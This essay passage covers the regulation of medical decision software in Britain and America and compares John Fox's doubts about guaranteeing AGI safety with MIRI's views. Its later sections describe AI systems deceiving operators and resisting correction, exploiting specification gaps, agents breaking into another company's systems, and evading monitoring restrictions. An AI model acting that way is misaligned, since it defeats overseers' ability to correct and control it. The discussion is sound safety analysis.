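Fox and Thomson had already looked into the legal side of the duty and found no court cases about harm from decision software. After taking legal advice, they concluded that a court would almost certainly hold that a supplier owes a duty to patients and to clinicians who use the product in good faith. The duty would probably extend to a company that sells someone else's system under licence. Disclaimers would offer limited protection, and insurance would not repair a damaged reputation. The best defence would be a record showing that the supplier had followed accepted good practice, but apparently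 no accepted standards existed.

They also wanted the duty to apply to individual employees. Under their proposal, members of the development and support team might sign a safety policy as part of their contracts, and managers would consider safety in staff reviews. Even people in marketing should understand that their decisions could harm a patient.

England now requires part of what Fox and Thomson proposed, so regulation has achieved something that persuasion had not. According to NHS England, any health IT system that could affect patient safety must comply with two standards, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that uses it. Both the manufacturer and the organisation must log hazards and reduce them, and a clinical safety officer must sign off the safety case. These tools were common in other industries long before Fox wrote about them, so he may deserve little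 of the credit.

A legal duty of care alone offers limited protection because it usually takes effect after someone has been hurt, and only if the patient discovers that software was involved. Regulators can act before a product reaches anyone, which is the main attraction of Fox's comparison with medicines.

### How far software resembles a drug

Lawrence Tallon runs Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). In June 2026 he told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) inquiry why rules designed for medicines fit AI badly. Those rules are based on the assumptions that a product takes years to develop, costs hundreds of millions of pounds or more, stays the same after approval, and treats a fairly common disease. Tallon thought AI would change all four.

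Fox's comparison is weakest in assuming that a product stays the same. A tablet contains the same molecule ten years after its trial, so the results still apply, but a software company can change its program every week. Regulators' main response is a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out how much a product may change before it needs approval again. For a dosing program, such a plan might let the developer retrain the program on new blood counts if its accuracy stays above a fixed level, but require a new application before the program covers another drug.

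Regulators also need a product to have a stated use, because they judge the evidence against that use. This works well enough for a specialist system such as LISA but badly for a general-purpose language model. Tallon told the committee that a product such as ChatGPT needs approval as a medical device only if its maker presents it as having a medical use, though he accepted that people use such models outside their intended purpose. A doctor could put the same question about chemotherapy to an approved dosing program and to a chatbot, and only the dosing program's maker would have had to meet the rules for medical devices. Medicines raise a milder form of this problem, since doctors sometimes prescribe a drug for a condition its maker never tested it on.

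Whether software counts as a medical device can depend on very small differences in wording. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that participants at a February 2026 meeting thought a language model that tells a user "You have this disease" probably counts as a medical device, while one that says "You may have this disease" might not. They also thought disclaimers were inadequate, much as Fox and Thomson's lawyers had, and that if a regulated product refuses too many questions, patients may turn to an unregulated one that answers everything.

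Britain regulates medical devices less strictly than medicines. The MHRA licenses medicines itself, but private companies assess most devices, and manufacturers can declare for themselves that a product in the lowest risk class, Class I, meets the rules. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a report by the trade publication HTN, says that many AI products have entered the market this way, so nobody understands their risks well. Fox assumed that makers of medical equipment must show that their products are safe and effective before selling them, which overstates how strictly this part of the market is regulated.

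The best reply to these difficulties is Fox and Thomson's 2003 proposal to make scrutiny proportionate to risk. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which the MHRA had set up a year earlier, developed this idea in September 2026. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission wants new AI models to start with the equivalent of a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would use them under close supervision, and a model would get fuller authorisation once it had performed well. Monitoring would continue as long as the product was in use, and the MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers, including fines. The government promised to respond formally later.

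More of the evidence would come from patients after release than is usual for drugs. Monitoring thousands of patients can reveal a one-in-1,000 fault that a small trial would miss. But the fault will harm some of those patients before it is found, and someone has to do the monitoring. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the health service had the capacity and skills.

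Fox advised AI researchers to lead the debate on safety if they wanted rules "to our liking". Researchers know best how their systems fail, but if suppliers always put customers before safety, as Fox believed, that is a reason not to let them lead. The British commission seems a better model. It took evidence from more than 12,000 people, including patients, clinicians and developers.

### American rules and the doctor as safeguard

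In 2016 Congress removed some decision software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it revised in January 2026. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), sets out the four conditions. To escape regulation as a device, software must:

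- not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment;
- display or analyse medical information;
- support or advise a health professional, not a patient;
- let that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Fox's systems suited the last condition unusually well because they listed the arguments for and against every option. American law can accept visible reasoning in place of device regulation, but Fox wanted it in addition to active safety management.

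The revised guidance is slightly more relaxed than the 2022 version. The FDA will now generally leave alone a program that offers a single recommendation if only one is "clinically appropriate", a phrase it does not define. It still regulates programs whose advice needs a response within about 24 hours, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by Cooley, another law firm. The FDA presented the revision as a way to promote innovation in AI, but the guidance does not mention AI, so Covington thinks developers of chatbots for doctors are no clearer about how the rules apply to them. The agency also did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

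The exemption relies on doctors to notice bad advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, could make them less likely to do so. The FDA takes this danger seriously, but Cooley points out that the only support it cites is a 2004 journal article from an institute of aeronautics. The TADS trial provides no evidence on the question because its program never gave wrong advice.

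Fox also worried that AI might deskill the professionals who remain responsible for patients. Unlike automation bias, which affects decisions made while using the program, deskilling would leave doctors worse at their jobs even without it. His group's breast cancer trial could not have detected this, because the average clinician finished all ten cases in 37 minutes. A proper test would measure doctors' unaided performance before they start using the software and again after months of regular use. If their skills decline, a rule that depends on their independent judgement will protect patients less each year.

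### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has begun to let software issue prescriptions. In October 2026 the state added three AI pilots, covering acne prescriptions, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot lets Nolla Health's software issue a patient's first prescription. It will last one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026).

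*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians still review the software's work in three stages and that prices start at $4.99 a month.

The staged design resembles the British commission's L-plates, and the pilot limits possible harm by starting with acne and topical treatments. It also goes further than Fox's trials, in which a clinician always made the final decision. How much the pilot can prove depends on how many patients it treats. If physicians checked 1,000 cases and found no serious mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 0.3%. A regulator might reasonably accept that uncertainty for acne creams, but 1,000 cases would be far too few for the chemotherapy doses that LISA calculated.

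## Why Fox doubted that a general AI could be guaranteed safe, and where he differed from MIRI

Software for acne creams and software for chemotherapy doses have one thing in common: people can say in advance what each is for and roughly how it could do harm. Fox's doubts about AGI start where that stops being true. He spread his reasons over two answers in the interview, but they form a single argument:

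1. A simple robot has few behaviours, so HAZOP is probably enough to make it safe. Where nobody can tolerate a software failure, engineers can add formal specification and model checking.
2. A specialist system does more, but existing methods can make it reliable in situations that its designers anticipate.
3. People will expect a general system to handle problems that they cannot solve themselves, including hazards that its designers never anticipated.
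4. Existing methods therefore cannot guarantee that a general system is safe.

Fox also said that a guarantee might be impossible in principle and that nobody yet knows what "safe" means "in computational terms", but he did not argue for either claim.

### Hazards nobody foresaw

Fox had worked out most of this argument two decades earlier. In a 2013 MIRI post on transparency, Muehlhauser quoted a 1993 paper in which Fox warned that formal methods are only as good as "the specifier's ability to anticipate" hazards. Fox contrasted closed systems, whose designers can in principle know everything that affects performance, with open ones, whose surroundings nobody can monitor completely. He thought all real systems were open to some extent. A proof about a dosing program, for example, depends on the laboratory sending the right blood count and the database returning the right patient's record.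 Fox did not think combining hazard analysis, proof, testing and fault-tolerant design would solve the problem, because all of them require the design team to predict the conditions of use.

By that reasoning, a household robot should be hard to guarantee safe, since a home with toddlers, pets and stairs is a very open environment. Fox's confidence makes sense only because the robot can do so little. If its motor is too weak to hurt anyone, its designers don't need to predict every way a child might get in front of it. A general system lacks this protection because it is meant to do many things.

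Step 4 is too broad as it stands, though. A hospital with 1,000 drugs has about 500,000 possible pairs and 166 million possible triples. No team could review them one by one, but a proof or a general safety rule, like the one Fox's colleagues applied to cisplatin and gentamicin, can cover them all at once.

The main difficulty is harm that the specification omits. Cisplatin and gentamicin can both damage hearing as well as the kidneys. If the database records only the kidney damage, a program could provably obey every rule and still leave patients deaf. An AGI would probably face this problem more often than a dosing program, since it would work in fields where nobody has compiled the hazards and might propose untried treatments.

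### Human error as evidence

Fox also asked whether anyone could ensure that an AGI would be safe if human experts are not. This is the weakest step in his case, and his own research is evidence against it. In the breast cancer trial, experienced clinicians made far fewer potentially critical errors when they had his group's software. Programs don't get tired or forget a guideline, so they can be reliable at tasks where people are not.

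Human error is a reason to doubt an AGI only if the AGI would fail for the same reason. Suppose experts are wrong in 10% of difficult cases. In 6% of cases they overlook something medicine already knows, and in 4% nobody knows the right answer. A machine that never overlooked anything would cut the error rate to 4%, but it would need new medical knowledge to go lower. Fox's question is a reason for doubt only in that 4% of cases, where it repeats step 3.

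Fox also switched between two standards of safety. One was RED's aim of matching human competence, which is easier to meet the more mistakes people make. The other was a guarantee, which patients don't get from their doctors or medicines.

Fox may have called himself optimistic in the same sentence as his doubts because a system with no safety guarantee might still harm fewer patients than doctors do. This is a guess, since he did not spell it out. The comparison with doctors is reassuring only when harm comes one patient at a time and engineers can learn from each case, whereas MIRI was worried about a failure that nobody would get to learn from.

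### What MIRI already accepted

Muehlhauser had reached much the same view of proofs eleven months before the interview. His examples in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) came from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his system only by factoring a very large number. But nobody had shown that factoring is hard, and Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message. Proofs can also be wrong. Boldyreva and colleagues published a "provably secure" signature scheme in 2007, and two years later Hwang and colleagues broke it easily because the four-page proof contained an error.

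Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could be certain of an AGI's safety either, since the specification might omit something people care about and the proof might contain a mistake. Fox had made the point about specifications in 1993. Muehlhauser thought this problem would be much worse for AGI than for encryption because specifying good goals requires philosophy, which people do badly. He still wanted proofs, and summed up MIRI's message partly as "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." Fox never claimed anything so strong, and Muehlhauser's post gives little argument for it.

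Muehlhauser did not expect anyone to verify a whole AGI. In MIRI's published notes of his January 2014 conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, he imagined a fairly small, verified core that made the decisions, surrounded by unverified software for vision and movement. He took as his model seL4, an operating system kernel that Gerwin Klein had verified, and thought that engineers might verify a core a few orders of magnitude larger within a couple of decades. Earlier in the conversation, Steinhardt had said that researchers were already fairly good at finding proofs, and that writing formal requirements that match what people want was much harder.

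Muehlhauser and Steinhardt had also discussed the limits of ordinary safety engineering at a meeting in October 2013, according to *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser compared a safe AGI to a Mars robot, whose engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt disliked the comparison because Mars is such a restricted environment. He said "there's not that much stuff" in space. In Fox's terms, a Mars robot is closer to a closed system. Muehlhauser agreed that a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than any human, would be a lot harder to make safe. Tests would be less informative because it would operate in very different conditions from the tests.

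### Bad performance and bad goals

Fox and MIRI agreed that existing methods were not enough and that proofs were not guarantees. Their differences are harder to establish because Fox never compared his view with MIRI's. He called MIRI's concern "one worst case scenario", in which AI systems "decide to obliterate us", and neither endorsed nor rejected it. The differences described below are therefore inferred from what each side wrote.

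Fox listed three dangers of medical AI: programmers might make mistakes, the system's knowledge might lead it to recommend bad practice, and doctors might lose their skills. In the first two, the system does its job badly, whereas MIRI was mainly worried about a system that does its job extremely well but has the wrong goal.

Fox's word "decide" suggests malice, which MIRI did not have in mind. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) treats that reading as a common misconception and quotes an explanation by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. If a system optimises something that depends on *n* variables, but its objective includes only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. For example, a program told only to minimise a child's leukaemia cells would choose the largest dose available if more drug always kills more cells. It would ignore kidney function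 because that is not in the objective. This would happen without any bug in the code or hostility to the child.

A designer can fix that example by capping the dose. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), a research agenda that MIRI released three months after the interview, gives an example that is harder to fix, in which a superintelligence designed to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on. Its designers meant it to find a cure "without doing anything bad", but nobody can list everything that phrase covers.

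Fox's missing hazard and MIRI's missing goal are both gaps in a specification, and a powerful optimiser makes such gaps much more dangerous. Suppose that one plan in a million exploits a gap. A system that picked plans at random would hardly ever use it, but one that searches all million for the highest score will choose it whenever it scores best. Soares and Fallenstein described a small real case in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator. The program produced a circuit that worked as a crude radio, picking up signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant.

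The difference also affects whether competence shows that a system can be trusted. Fox told MIRI that RED's agents should be "as competent and hence as trustworthy as human agents". That inference is reasonable for PROforma, where people write the goals and the medical knowledge, and a doctor can inspect the arguments. It fails on Muehlhauser's view of more capable systems. In io9's *Can we build an artificial superintelligence that won’t kill us?*, he described capability as roughly "orthogonal" to goals, so making a system smarter only makes it better at whatever it already aims for. People trust competent doctors partly because they also expect them to care about patients and fear losing their licence. An AGI would not have either motive unless someone managed to build it in.

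Fox's list of dangers does not include harm from an agent's own choices. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes an example from July 2026, when AI agents broke into another company's systems, and links to an August investigation by the evaluation group METR.

MIRI's argument also casts doubt on one of Fox's main safeguards. In 1990 he had wanted a skilled supervisor to be able to overrule the machine. Soares and Fallenstein argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a superintelligence would by default have reasons to deceive its operators and resist correction. They wanted a design that would shut down when someone pressed a button but would have no incentive to make anyone press it or to stop them, and the best proposal they knew of was only a partial solution.

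### Regulation or new theory

Fox proposed a duty of care and regulation, whereas MIRI in 2014 proposed developing new theory. Soares and Fallenstein thought theory had to come before practice wherever mistakes could kill people. They called program verification "absolutely crucial" but left it out of their agenda because many other researchers were already working on it. They also thought verification would not be enough. Existing techniques might ensure that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but verifying an AI general that runs an entire war would be a different problem, since it would invent strategies that nobody expects.

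This is very close to Fox's step from specialist systems to general ones. Fox saw unforeseen situations as a reason to doubt any guarantee, whereas Soares and Fallenstein treated them as a research problem. They wanted to understand an agent well enough to know why it would behave as intended even in situations its programmers had not foreseen.

One part of the agenda gives a more precise meaning to Fox's remark that guarantees may be impossible in principle. Suppose that an AI reasons in a formal system *T* and wants to build a smarter successor that also relies on proofs in *T*. It cannot work out everything the successor will do, because then the successor would not be smarter. It needs a general reason to trust the successor's proofs. Write □φ for "*T* proves φ". The AI would like to establish, for every statement φ:

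□φ → φ

The principle □φ → φ means that whatever *T* proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, if *T* proves □φ → φ for some statement φ, then *T* also proves φ. So if *T* proved the principle for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

Soares and Fallenstein called this the "Löbian obstacle" and reported partial solutions in simplified models. It blocks one natural way for an AI to certify its successors, but it does not show that a safe AGI is impossible. Engineers outside the system can use other evidence, such as tests. Nothing in the interview suggests that Fox had this obstacle in mind.

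Fox's experience exposes a weakness in MIRI's 2014 plan. RED produced theory and design principles for safer software, but commercial suppliers showed little interest in them. Similarly, even a complete theory of safe AGI would protect nobody if the companies building AGI ignored it.

In 2023 MIRI made policy its first objective, and it now seeks an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI wrote that it expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out draft terms under which countries would stop dangerous advances until development could continue without such risks.

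MIRI and Fox agreed that the law has to restrain developers, but they wanted different laws. Fox compared AI to medicines, which a company may make and test before applying to sell them. MIRI thinks that building a superintelligence is itself the dangerous step, so a review before sale would come too late. Fox was optimistic, while Muehlhauser told io9 that he was "pretty pessimistic" about humanity solving the problem in time.

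### Cheaper proofs

Fox complained in 1993 that formal methods were difficult, slow and perhaps practical only for modest applications. Muehlhauser told Steinhardt that he was "fairly optimistic" about one remedy, program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to meet a formal specification. Muehlhauser thought better synthesis and large libraries of verified code could make his larger verified core possible.

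Fox's main objection would remain even if proofs were easier to produce, since someone would still have to decide what to prove. For example, a computer might prove that single-threaded programs built from a software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That proof would not cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, or show that the library's results are correct. The absence of memory errors is at least easy to define formally, but nobody has a formal definition of safe medical advice.

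*Provably safe systems* (2023) is more hopeful. It argues that researchers need not accept neural networks as black boxes, because they could study a network's internal workings, convert what it has learned into a formal representation, and reason about that. If this worked, it would make a learned system more like Fox's own programs, which people could inspect. In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), written for the British research agency ARIA, Dalrymple proposed combining proofs with scientific models of the world. He began by acknowledging that no technical solution was yet known, which was also Fox's position in 2014.

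*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* disputes that proofs can give guarantees about complex AI in the physical world, where engineers have only estimates. A guarantee that a DNA synthesis machine will never make a dangerous pathogen would be extremely valuable, but an estimate that it will do so 1% of the time would be much less so. Fox's distinction between open and closed systems supports this objection, because a proof about a patient is really a proof about a model of the patient, which will leave things out.

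An estimate can still be good enough if the possible harm is limited. A safety case can use such an estimate because it has to show only that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. With a general system, the developer has to cover uses that nobody has stated. The developer might argue that the system is not capable enough to cause a disaster, but that argument no longer holds once a stronger version replaces the system. Otherwise, the developer has to argue that monitoring and restrictions would stop the system even if it tried to cause harm. That depends on people foreseeing how the system might get around the restrictions, which is the same difficulty Fox raised about hazards.

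### Leaving the decision to a person

In practice Fox relied on human approval. He expected surgeons to stay in charge of surgical robots, and doubted that robots with a wide range of mental abilities were feasible yet for surgery. He was more cautious than Moustris and colleagues, whose 2011 review he cited and who expected autonomous surgical robots to become standard.

He made the same choice in his own software six years later. In *The CREDO stack*, Fox described Pathfinder, a PROforma system for the care of COVID-19 patients. It could suggest diagnoses, choose tests and propose treatment plans. It could technically commit to decisions on its own, but Fox's team had it make recommendations for a person to approve. Nobody had yet tried it in a clinic.

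A person's approval protects patients only if that person can judge the recommendation. Fox acknowledged that Pathfinder could explain many of its individual decisions but was weak at explaining its plans, including what it would do next and why. A doctor who knows the COVID-19 guidelines can partly make up for that. The doctor would have much less basis for judging recommendations from the "clinical super-intelligence" that Fox imagined, because people would want it most for cases they could not work out themselves.
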